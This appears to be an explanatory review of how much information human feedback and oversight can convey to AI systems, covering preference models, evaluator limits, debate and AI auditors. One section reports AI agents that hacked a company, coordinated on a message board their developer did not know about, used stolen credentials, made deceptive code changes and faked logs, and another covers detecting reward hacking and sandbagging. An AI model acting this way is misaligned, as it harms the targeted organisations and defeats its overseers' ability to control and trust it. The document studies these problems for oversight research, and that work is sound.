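Uneven attention can mislead a learner even when most evaluators choose correctly. In an example from Xing, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. B and C could, for instance, have the same layout, so the differences between them stand out, while A is organized differently and is hard to compare with either. The last column gives the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair.

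| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Evaluators who choose the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 58% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52% | 57% |

In a Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In log-odds, A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, so A should lead C by 0.6, but the evaluators' choices give a lead of only 0.1. No set of rewards fits all three pairs, and the best fit spreads the discrepancy of 0.5 about equally among them, which lowers A's lead over B from 0.1 to about −0.07. The fitted rewards are roughly 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though majorities prefer A to both B and C.

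More answers of the same kind only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking. Xing finds the same order when evaluators choose correctly 60%, 88% and 60% of the time, so the reversal isn't limited to nearly random choices. But the reversal depends on how often the developer shows each pair. With the small log-odds in the table, A would rank first if evaluators compared A and B more than about twice as often as each of the other pairs.

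A reward function can reproduce the log-odds exactly only if they add up to zero around every cycle, such as from A to B to C and back to A. If evaluators are unbiased and equally attentive to all pairs, the log-odds meet this condition and the rewards are only rescaled. Some biases also meet it. For example, if evaluators have a fixed preference for concise answers, a Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly with conciseness included in the reward.

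### Why more comparisons don't reveal the cause

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. Very different situations could produce this result:

| Situation | Bias η | Attention β | True difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better, and evaluators see it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is far better, but evaluators miss most of the difference | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| The answers are equally good, but A has a more familiar format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
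| A is worse, but its format more than makes up for it | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Each comparison measures only the total, η + βΔ, and repeating it measures that total more precisely. Xing proves that for any reward function and any levels of attention, some set of biases reproduces the data exactly. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind therefore can't determine which reward function is correct.

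Ruling out bias lets the comparisons reveal which answer is better, but not by how much. Any reward function that orders each compared pair as the majority does will still fit the data, given suitable levels of attention.

Some methods let β vary with the evaluator's expertise or the form of feedback, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes it depend on the context and the response. Xing's result implies that these methods need evidence about β from outside the comparisons.

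A developer could get some of that evidence by changing the conditions of the comparison. Swapping the positions of two answers reveals a bias toward one side of the screen. If an even split becomes lopsided once evaluators have more time or better tools, they probably couldn't see the difference before. Xing proposes future experiments on evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance. Debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers, is one proposed way to raise evaluators' attention.

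### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies, real comparisons should contain cycles in which the log-odds don't add up. Xing looked for these cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis treats each model as a single item, whichever answers it gave. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, removed the ties, kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest group of models that these pairs connect. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

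The test measures the cyclic share, the part of the variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It is 31% in the example with answers A, B and C, and was 4.2% in the votes. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and few reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The votes therefore contain a small pattern that single scores can't explain. After a correction for noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

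Xing cautions that the result is consistent with limited attention but doesn't establish it as the cause. The votes combine different people and prompts, which can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention. For example, if a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The analysis also covers only the pairs the platform chose to show.

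The result depends on how ties, which made up 31% of all votes, are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the p-value rose to 0.06, and when pairs with few comparisons were also included, the excess was no longer significant. The excess was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but the data were too sparse to confirm it (p = 0.088). Mathematics prompts showed no excess, although mistakes in mathematics can also be hard to spot.

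### Limits set by the evaluator's capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives limits that apply whatever form the feedback takes. It models an evaluator who first forms a judgment about the target and then expresses it. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can pass on, and the smaller capacity limits the whole process. An evaluator who overlooks a flaw loses information at the first stage, while one who notices it but can only click A or B loses information at the second.

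Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each requiring a different behavior, and the evaluator's feedback conveys at most C bits. Then

chance of learning the wrong target ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log M

This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It resembles the counting bound but also covers learners that sometimes fail. With 2^20 targets and a capacity of 10 bits, the learner is wrong at least 45% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes at least 18 bits.

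Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome this limit. This follows from the setup, in which each target gets only one feedback message and labels about other targets add no information about it. When evaluators answer many questions about the same target, information can accumulate, as it does in Xing's bounds. The limit would still apply if it came from the evaluator's understanding, since a person who knows only 10 bits about the target can't convey more, however many questions they answer.

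Cao also gives an upper bound on the error, which is the sum of the error on the training feedback and a term that depends on how much the system has learned from that feedback. Evaluator capacity limits the second term, but this limit doesn't shrink as the number of examples grows. With a capacity of 1 bit per example, the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most about 59%, even if the system fits its training feedback perfectly. Above about 2.9 bits, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The guarantee weakens as the evaluator becomes more capable because of how the bound is proved, not because better feedback makes the system worse.

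The two bounds apply to the same error only if the training data and the measure of error match those in the lower bound. Cao doesn't measure the capacity of any real evaluator, so the bounds can't show how close current training is to a limit. Cao suggests that once a system has learned all the useful information in the feedback, further training fits the evaluator's habits and mistakes, which could explain why models flatter their users. The bounds are compatible with that explanation but don't test it.

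### What response times can add

The time an evaluator takes to choose could provide some of the information that the choice leaves out, and a platform can record it at almost no cost. Most work on this uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favor of A, and the threshold a is the amount of evidence the person requires. The model predicts that

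log-odds of choosing A = 2av

average decision time = a × tanh(av) / v

An evaluator with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 0.1 sees a large difference but decides hastily, while one with a drift of 0.1 and a threshold of 1 sees a small difference and decides carefully. Both choose the better answer 55% of the time, so choices alone can't distinguish haste from a small difference. Response times can, because the hasty evaluator takes only a hundredth of the time.

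*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) combines choices and response times in one estimate of the reward, treating the drift as the true reward difference. Response times help most when choices are predictable. In the simplest case, evaluators repeat a single comparison. If they pick the better item 99.8% of the time, the paper's formulas imply that recording times reduces the number of answers needed for a given precision by a factor of about 34. There is almost no reduction when choices are split nearly evenly. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image-preference task, the method estimated rewards more accurately than a method using choices alone.

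Response times can also help when evaluators disagree. Suppose three quarters of them mildly prefer B, with a drift of 0.5 toward B, and the rest strongly prefer A, with a drift of 3 toward A. The average drift favors A by 0.375, but with a threshold of 1, only 45% of the choices are for A. The people who prefer A decide almost three times as fast. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together are enough to identify the average preference, even if every evaluator is anonymous and answers only once. On simulated data and a dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, their method did about as well as one that was given the threshold, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased however much data it used.

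Their proof assumes that all evaluators have the same threshold. Otherwise, a person who decides everything quickly would seem to have strong preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times also help models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. Choices alone aren't always enough for this adaptation, but choices and response times together are.

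Xing examined response times from other researchers' experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Measured against the known true difference, a choice conveyed 0.33 bits about the difference's direction and size together but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time conveyed 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference in angle influenced some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'.

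Xing argues that response times can therefore help distinguish a close pair from one with a large difference that evaluators fail to resolve. But in this experiment, everything the participants needed was on the screen. If an evaluator never notices a security flaw in a program, no evidence about it builds up, so the drift is close to zero and the response is slow and almost random, just as for two equally good programs. The evaluator might also decide quickly based on something superficial. In both cases, response times reflect the difference the evaluator perceives, which may not be the true one.

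Long outputs create a further problem, because much of the measured time goes into reading. Sawarni and colleagues assume a constant reading time in their main analysis but note that reading time may depend on the text when the outputs are language. Echenique and colleagues say that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times.

### Modeling what the evaluator believes

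An alternative is to work out what evaluators believed they saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. Ordinary training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could infer that they wanted the ball grasped.

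Lang and Forré describe behavior by its features, such as "the program works" or "the program has a security flaw". The true value of a behavior is the sum of the rewards for the features it has. The evaluator's feedback is the sum of the rewards for the features they believe it has. Suppose a working program is worth 5 points and a security flaw costs 8:

| Program | Actual features | Features the evaluator believes it has | Evaluator's score | True value |
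|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Works, hidden flaw | Works | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | Works, obvious flaw | Works, flaw | −3 | −3 |

From programs 1 and 2 alone, a learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would infer that security flaws don't matter, while a learner that accounts for the evaluator missing the flaw would infer nothing about them. Program 3 provides the missing information, because the score drops by 8 when the evaluator notices the flaw. The second learner can then correct the value of program 2, which nobody judged correctly, to −3.

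Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they see in some case. Evaluators can therefore miss some flaws, as long as they notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. This is consistent with Xing's result that reward and attention can't be separated, because Lang and Forré additionally assume that the learner is given the evaluator's beliefs and that a flaw is equally bad wherever it occurs.

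Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for a limited view. In another example, a robot hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from one side, so they can't tell the front row from the back row. If the learner knows that the evaluator doesn't care how the scene is rotated or mirrored, the feedback still reveals when pressing is good. Without that knowledge, some reward functions that treat mirror-image situations differently fit the feedback equally well.

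In practice, nobody can list all the features that matter to a person or the beliefs they form about each output. Lang and Forré show that an exact list isn't necessary, as long as the learner's model is flexible enough to represent the evaluator's features and beliefs and the feedback leaves no ambiguity within that model. They propose building one from a capable AI model in four steps:

1. Use the AI model's internal representation of an output as a description of its actual features.
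2. Create a second version of the model that understands outputs only as well as the evaluator does, for instance by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable stage of training.
3. Find the reward weights that best predict the evaluator's feedback from the second version's representations.
4. Apply the same weights to the original model's representations to estimate the true value of each output.

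They call the second step the most speculative part of the proposal, because the second version has to overlook whatever the evaluator overlooks. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing how it represents the output internally. If the model still represents a flaw that the evaluator missed, the learner will again conclude that the flaw is harmless.

Comparisons, unlike direct scoring, determine the evaluator's scores only up to an added constant. This can distort the inferred values, because an AI model's representations generally lack the property needed to prevent it. Lang and Forré leave open how much this matters in practice and haven't tested the proposal on a real model.

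## How much feedback is needed as tasks grow longer and harder to judge

An evaluator has to read or watch an output before judging it. For a chatbot's reply, this may take a minute. An AI agent, which carries out a task on its own over many steps, can work for days and leave a record of millions of words, yet the evaluator may still respond only by choosing between two outputs. How much evaluators can read and how much they can say are separate limits on oversight, and longer tasks mainly make the limit on reading more restrictive.

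In the earlier example, an evaluator who made 30 comparisons an hour, at half a bit each, had an oversight bandwidth of 15 bits an hour. If each output takes ten hours to judge, comparing two takes 20 hours and still conveys half a bit, so a person who works 2,000 hours a year conveys 50 bits a year. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that people judge long outputs as accurately as short ones.

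### How much an overseer should read

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for one person to judge. A human overseer answers a difficult question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving those to copies of the current AI model. Developers then train a new model to give the answers this team would give, and repeat the process with the new model.

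IDA could use two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on each input, reads as much of it as possible and can respond to any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set and passes longer material on without reading it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 (about 100 bits) probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is roughly two words and seven words.

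Such a tight limit would protect the overseer from manipulation. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt a person's judgment, and because IDA uses many copies of the overseer, one corrupted copy could spread the harmful input to the others. If the set of inputs is small enough, developers can try to verify that none of them has this effect. In principle, they could record the overseer's answer to every input and replace the person with a lookup table.

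Critics object that a system trained this way couldn't compete with other AI systems, because people who see a whole task use knowledge they can't put into words or divide into small pieces. For example, a translator who saw only two words at a time would translate badly. Christiano accepted that a low-bandwidth overseer would do some tasks worse than an ordinary person, but thought it could learn to use outside help safely, such as human translators. Someone would still have to work out how to reason in such small steps, and the AI system would then learn those steps instead of human judgment. Another option is to let overseers read freely but filter out dangerous inputs first.

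High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers differ in what they read rather than in the feedback they give. Even a high-bandwidth overseer who studies a plan for a day conveys at most one bit by approving or rejecting it.

### Finding one good plan in 10 billion

*All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* records a dispute on the forum LessWrong about whether people could provide enough bits of information to find a good plan. It began with a post about a hypothetical request to an AI system for a plan to cure cancer. Most conceivable plans fail, and according to the post, most of the ones that would work involve gaining power in ways that harm people. So someone inspecting plans one at a time would have to read a great many to find a good one.

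The researcher jsteinhardt asked why it matters whether 1% or 0.00000001% of plans are good. Finding one plan in 100 takes log2 100, or about 7 bits, and finding one in 10 billion takes about 33, not a large difference. Another user, habryka, objected that judging a single plan might take ten hours of thought.

If every answer conveyed a full bit, 33 answers would take 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work. But when an evaluator approves or rejects randomly chosen plans, nearly every answer is "no" and conveys almost nothing. The evaluator would find a good plan after 10 billion evaluations on average, which would take about 11 million years. (habryka's own figure was 100,000 years, because it took the share of good plans to be 1 in 100 million.)

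jsteinhardt replied that developers would train a neural network to imitate the evaluator's judgments and then use reinforcement learning to find plans that the network rates highly. A computer would do most of the evaluations, so people would only have to provide enough answers to train the network. Those answers could also be more informative than approval or rejection. Evaluators could say which of two bad plans is better, or which part of a plan is bad. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better of two attempts, long before any attempt succeeded.

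A longer version of Xu and colleagues' step-by-step problem shows how much this can help. Suppose a plan has ten steps with ten options each, which makes 10 billion possible plans, and only one is right at every step. The table assumes evaluators never make mistakes and spend ten hours on each plan.

| Feedback | Plans the evaluator reads | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a random plan | 10 billion on average | 100 billion |
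| Which of two plans is better, with ties allowed | At most 81 | 810 |
| Number of the first wrong step | At most 90 | 900 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | At most 10 | 100 |

With comparisons, the learner changes one step at a time and gets a judgment of whether the new plan is better than the original. Finding the right option for each step takes at most eight comparisons, because if the original option and eight alternatives are all equally bad, the tenth option must be right.

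The comparisons are useful only if a plan with more correct steps looks better. A ten-digit combination lock stays shut whether nine digits are correct or none are. habryka gave the example of reversing a hash function, a scrambling procedure whose output is easy to check and very hard to undo. Recognizing a good answer is therefore not always enough to find one. habryka also said that breaking into a computer system is easy to recognize but hard to get an AI system to do. That example no longer holds, because AI agents broke into a company's systems in July 2026, as described below.

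jsteinhardt defended a weaker claim, that being able to tell good answers from bad ones is usually enough for the kinds of problems that come up in machine learning. In an earlier reply, jsteinhardt had called 33 bits far too optimistic and given a 50% chance that the number needed is between 1,000 and 100,000. habryka had more hope for detailed feedback than for rankings, but doubted that people would find a way to give it on such plans.

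### What the learner already knows

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before it receives any feedback, so it already assigns some behaviors far higher probabilities than others. This makes random plans a poor model of current AI systems. If the model assigns the target behavior probability p, the feedback has to supply about log2(1/p) bits to single it out. The table shows how much difference this makes when each evaluation takes ten hours.

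| Initial chance of the target | Bits needed | Hours if each evaluation conveys 1 bit | Average hours with approval or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 33 | 330 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 200 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 33 | 100 |

Better initial knowledge helps most when feedback carries little information. If only 1 in 10 billion of a model's initial attempts is acceptable, training it by approval and rejection is hopeless. At 1 in 1,000, giving the feedback would take one person about five years, and at 1 in 10, two or three weeks. This effect of initial knowledge is the strongest general answer to habryka's objection. It also fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that changing 208 bits of a pretrained model made it much better at mathematics.

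However, nobody can look up the probability that a model gives to a target such as "honest research advice". A developer could estimate it by sampling outputs and having people evaluate them carefully, but if one output in 1,000 is good, it takes about 1,000 evaluations to find one.

### Rivals that look just as good

The count of ten bits also assumes that feedback can distinguish the target from every other behavior to which the model assigns significant probability. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the target and 4 in 1,000 to producing whatever looks best to the evaluator. If the evaluator can't tell the results apart, both behaviors always receive the same feedback. Enough feedback can rule out every other behavior, but the second remains four times as likely as the target.

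The target's probability therefore rises from 0.1% to 20% and stays there. That rise takes 7.6 bits, and this evaluator can't supply the remaining 2.3 bits, however many outputs they judge. Those bits have to come from cases where the two behaviors visibly differ, such as a forecast whose outcome later becomes known. If evaluators could see the difference but rarely notice it, the attention bounds apply, and the remaining bits may take thousands of comparisons.

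In the LessWrong discussion, a user called JBlack made the related argument that the rarer good plans are, the more accurate the evaluator has to be. If one plan in 100 is good, an evaluator that wrongly approves one bad plan in a million will approve about 10,000 good plans for every bad one. If only one plan in 10 billion is good, the ratio is reversed.

jsteinhardt answered that evaluators can check their answers again and combine several sources of information. Two independent checks that each let through one bad plan in a million would together let through one in a trillion, so 100 good plans would pass for every bad one. JBlack replied that the checks wouldn't be independent. If even 1% of the errors come from a kind of flaw that no check detects, bad plans still outnumber good ones by 100 to 1 among those that pass.

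Reinforcement learning makes flaws that evaluators can't detect more likely to matter. Random sampling produces such flaws only by chance, but training strengthens whatever evaluators approve of, including the flaws they miss.

### What each form asks of the evaluator

More informative feedback could make up for the small number of evaluations, but it generally requires more skill. The table orders the forms of feedback by how much skill they require.

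| Form | What the evaluator must do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Recognize the better of two outputs | The evaluator can't see the difference that matters |
| Score | Rate an output on a consistent scale | The evaluator doesn't know how good an output could be |
| Critique | Follow the work and find the error | The evaluator can't follow some of the steps |
| Demonstration | Do the task | The evaluator can't do the task |

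A mathematician evaluating increasingly difficult proofs can at first write each proof themselves. Later, they can only check someone else's proof and find the faulty step. When harder proofs contain steps they can't verify, they can still roughly estimate how sound the argument seems. Eventually, they can only say which of two proofs looks more convincing, and that judgment may depend on style.

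As tasks get harder, the forms of feedback that can convey the most bits therefore tend to be the first that evaluators can no longer give. Corrections become impossible at about the same point as demonstrations, since the evaluator has to be able to do at least the step that went wrong. Once tasks are so hard that each evaluation takes days, comparisons may be the only feedback evaluators can still give.

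The order has exceptions. A reader who can't judge a long report as a whole may still spot a false statement about their hometown, and pointing it out is easier than scoring the report. But finding one error is much easier than working out which error came first or confirming that there are none.

Comparisons also become less attractive when reading takes up most of the evaluator's time, because each one requires reading two outputs. With the error rates assumed earlier, a five-level score conveys 0.84 bits and a comparison 0.53. At ten hours per output, the score provides about 0.08 bits an hour and the comparison about 0.03. The score's advantage disappears if scores for long outputs are much less consistent than scores for short ones.

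### Judging a long task in parts

Evaluators may still be able to give the more demanding forms of feedback if they judge small parts of a long output. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) assume that people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size. They study two-level systems in which the higher level sets a series of subgoals and the lower level works out how to reach each one.

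If evaluators can give scores, feedback on the small parts of a task is enough to learn the whole task. Yan and Lipton present an algorithm that does this, with an average regret per attempt that falls toward zero. If evaluators can only make comparisons, they must give feedback on both the parts and the overall plan.

Suppose a writer has limited time for a ten-chapter report, and extra work on chapter 3 means less work on chapter 7. If the extra work raises the score of chapter 3 by 5 points and lowers that of chapter 7 by 2, it is worthwhile. Comparisons of single chapters show only that one got better and the other got worse. To settle the trade-off, someone has to compare two outlines of the whole report, which are short enough to read. Similarly, comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't show whether an improvement on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

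Dividing a long output into parts lets an evaluator give more feedback for the same amount of reading. An evaluator who spends ten hours on a program could review it in 20 half-hour parts and give 20 scores instead of one. Those scores could convey up to 20 times as much information, and they show the learner which parts were good. The main risk is missing a flaw that no single part reveals, such as a security hole that arises only when two harmless pieces of code work together.

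### Hours of feedback and how to spend them

Early uses of RLHF on language models took on the order of thousands of hours of human feedback. Researchers have only rough intuitions about how much future systems will need. Some hope that a few hundred hours will be enough because models can learn from unlabeled data most of what people want. Others also expect the amount to be modest in the long run, but note that spending 1% of training costs on feedback would buy more than 100 times as much as the early projects used.

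If each comparison takes 20 hours and conveys half a bit, 5,000 hours of comparisons convey about 125 bits, well below jsteinhardt's range of 1,000 to 100,000 bits. A hundred times as many hours would convey about 12,500 bits, which is within that range. If tasks become long enough that comparisons take this much time, early RLHF budgets would be too small unless the form of feedback improves or the learner needs fewer bits.

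A developer with a fixed number of hours also has to choose between many quick labels and a few careful ones. Suppose the developer has 1,000 hours, a careful label takes ten hours and is right 95% of the time, and a quick label takes six minutes. The table shows the most information each option could convey if errors are random and yes and no are equally likely answers.

| Kind of label | Number of labels | Accuracy | Bits per label | Total bits |
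|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 95% | 0.71 | 71 |
| Quick, easier task | 10,000 | 60% | 0.029 | 290 |
| Quick, harder task | 10,000 | 52% | 0.0012 | 12 |

Quick labels are better than careful ones as long as they are right more than about 55% of the time. As tasks become harder to judge, the accuracy of quick labels falls toward 50%, and careful labels become the better choice. The comparison in the table no longer applies if quick labels are wrong in a consistent way, because collecting more of them only makes the learner more confident in the wrong target. A developer could use a few careful labels to check a larger set of quick ones for such errors.

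Experiments on this trade-off are at an early stage. Researchers have used labels from weak language models in place of human labels, and the two may differ in important ways. Long agent tasks, where the choice matters most, also need more study.

### When AI has to do the reading

People still do much of the checking of AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The paper also cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system may have needed less review because it gave better indications of where it might be wrong.

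Human review becomes impractical when many agents run for days. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI didn't know they had set up for this purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR, an evaluation organization, tried to find out what happened. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

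*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading all of them at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total.

The investigators therefore had agents based on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to inspect. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check samples, but short excerpts made little sense without a lot of context. A low-bandwidth overseer would face the same difficulty with every input.

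METR considers its reliance on these analysis agents a limitation, partly because they made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft graph and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a misleading description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second one suggested that, since other agents had approved the change, the first might have overstated the problem.

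The third reason is that the analysis agents may have been dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the hack. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The record was also not fully reliable. Agents had faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

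METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. The investigators faced the same choice as a developer with a fixed labeling budget, and they had to accept less reliable analysis because there was so much to read.

Hall and Thompson measured how well AI models detect misbehavior in an earlier set of transcripts that people had labeled for METR. With false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better result on a test, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to underperform, so sandbagging without such instructions might be harder to detect.

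These detection rates can still leave people with far too much to read. Suppose a company runs a million agents and one in 1,000 hides its abilities. A model that catches 80% of these agents finds 800, but it also flags about 50,000 harmless transcripts. At ten hours each, checking them would take about 500,000 hours, 100 times the 5,000-hour budget above. Stricter settings would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet suitable where catching nearly every case is very important.

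## How debate and AI-written critiques reduce what a human must check

Finding an error in a long output is usually harder than checking an error that someone else has found. A person with no time to read a million lines of calculation can still check whether line 412,007 follows from the line before. Debate uses this difference. In the form that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person judges which is right. Developers train both systems to win, so each gains from exposing the other's mistakes. If false answers are easier to attack than true ones, the best way to win is to argue for the true answer.

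### Checking one step out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. They consider a yes-or-no question f about an input of n bits. One debater, Alice, argues that the answer is no, and the other, Bob, argues that it is yes. Both know the input and can write as much as they like. The judge then reads single bits of the input and of the debate, and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of the question is

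DQC(f) = the smallest number of bits that lets the debater with the right answer always win, whatever the other debater does

The length of the debate doesn't count, only the part that the judge reads.

The main method for keeping this number small is cross-examination. Suppose the question is whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. A judge working alone has to read the whole file, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A circuit can compute the answer with 999,999 gates that each take two bits and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first gate combines the first two bits, and every later gate combines the previous gate's output with the next bit. The last gate outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the file is odd.

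Alice claims that the number is even. The debate then takes four steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's list ends in 1, which would concede the question, Bob can name the last gate instead.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits, and then three more bits: the output that Alice wrote for it and its two inputs.
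4. If the output is wrong, or if it is the last one and equals 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

The judge reads 23 bits in total. If the number of 1s is odd, the correct list ends in 1, so Alice must write at least one wrong output to end her list in 0, and Bob can point to that output. If the number is even, Alice can write the correct list, and the judge will find no error at any gate Bob names.

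For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log s + 3 bits, so doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. Shallow circuits can take even fewer. Suppose 1,024 input bits pass through ten layers that alternate between AND gates, which output 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one is. Alice claims that the final output is 0. The debaters start at the last gate and work back toward the input. At each AND gate, Alice points to an input she says is 0, and at each OR gate, Bob points to one he says is 1. After ten moves they reach a single input bit, and Alice wins if it is 0. The judge reads 11 bits, compared with 13 for cross-examination.

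### Which questions a judge can settle this way

The central theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long the calculation takes. For many board games, it includes the question of which player can force a win. The suffix "/poly" means the computer may also use a reference text prepared in advance, which is the same for all inputs of a given length and whose own length is limited to a fixed power of n. PSPACE/poly contains exactly the questions that debate can decide when both the length of the debate and the judge's work must stay below a fixed power of n. So if debate can settle a question within those limits, it can do so with a judge who reads at most a fixed multiple of log n bits.

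The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads everything and then reasons to a verdict. In the new version, Alice also writes out that reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. If the reasoning takes n³ steps for an input of n bits, the judge reads about 3 log n + 3 bits, or 63 for an input of a million bits.

For the other direction, a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ positions it might read across all possible debates. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, 2^ℓ is a fixed power of n. The debaters can skip any round the judge would never read, and a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do.

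The same count also gives a lower limit on ℓ. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of the n bits, so ℓ must be greater than log n. Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd therefore takes at least 20 bits, and cross-examination needs 23. Even a judge who picks bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log n − 3 bits, or 17.

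Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. That overstates the theorem, which allows any fixed multiple of log n queries, as the figure of 63 illustrates. But it would be hard to prove that some common kind of question needs many more. If a question with easily checked yes answers needed log n + 6 queries, any circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound proved so far for a specific question is about 5n.

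### What a verdict is worth

The judge reads 23 bits and gives a one-bit answer. Debate makes that answer more likely to be right about work the judge couldn't have assessed alone, but it doesn't let the answer carry more than one bit.

Suppose right and wrong outputs are equally common, and an evaluator who studies one for ten hours judges it correctly 52% of the time. The verdict conveys about 0.0012 bits. If debate reduces the task to a step that the judge can check in six minutes with 90% accuracy, the verdict conveys 0.53 bits. Oversight bandwidth rises from about 0.0001 bits an hour to about 5.

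Bob supplies the critique by naming the faulty step, so the judge only has to supply a label. Reading so little may also protect the judge. A judge who reads 23 bits could see about 8 million different messages, fewer than the 100 million that Christiano guessed would probably be safe for a low-bandwidth overseer.

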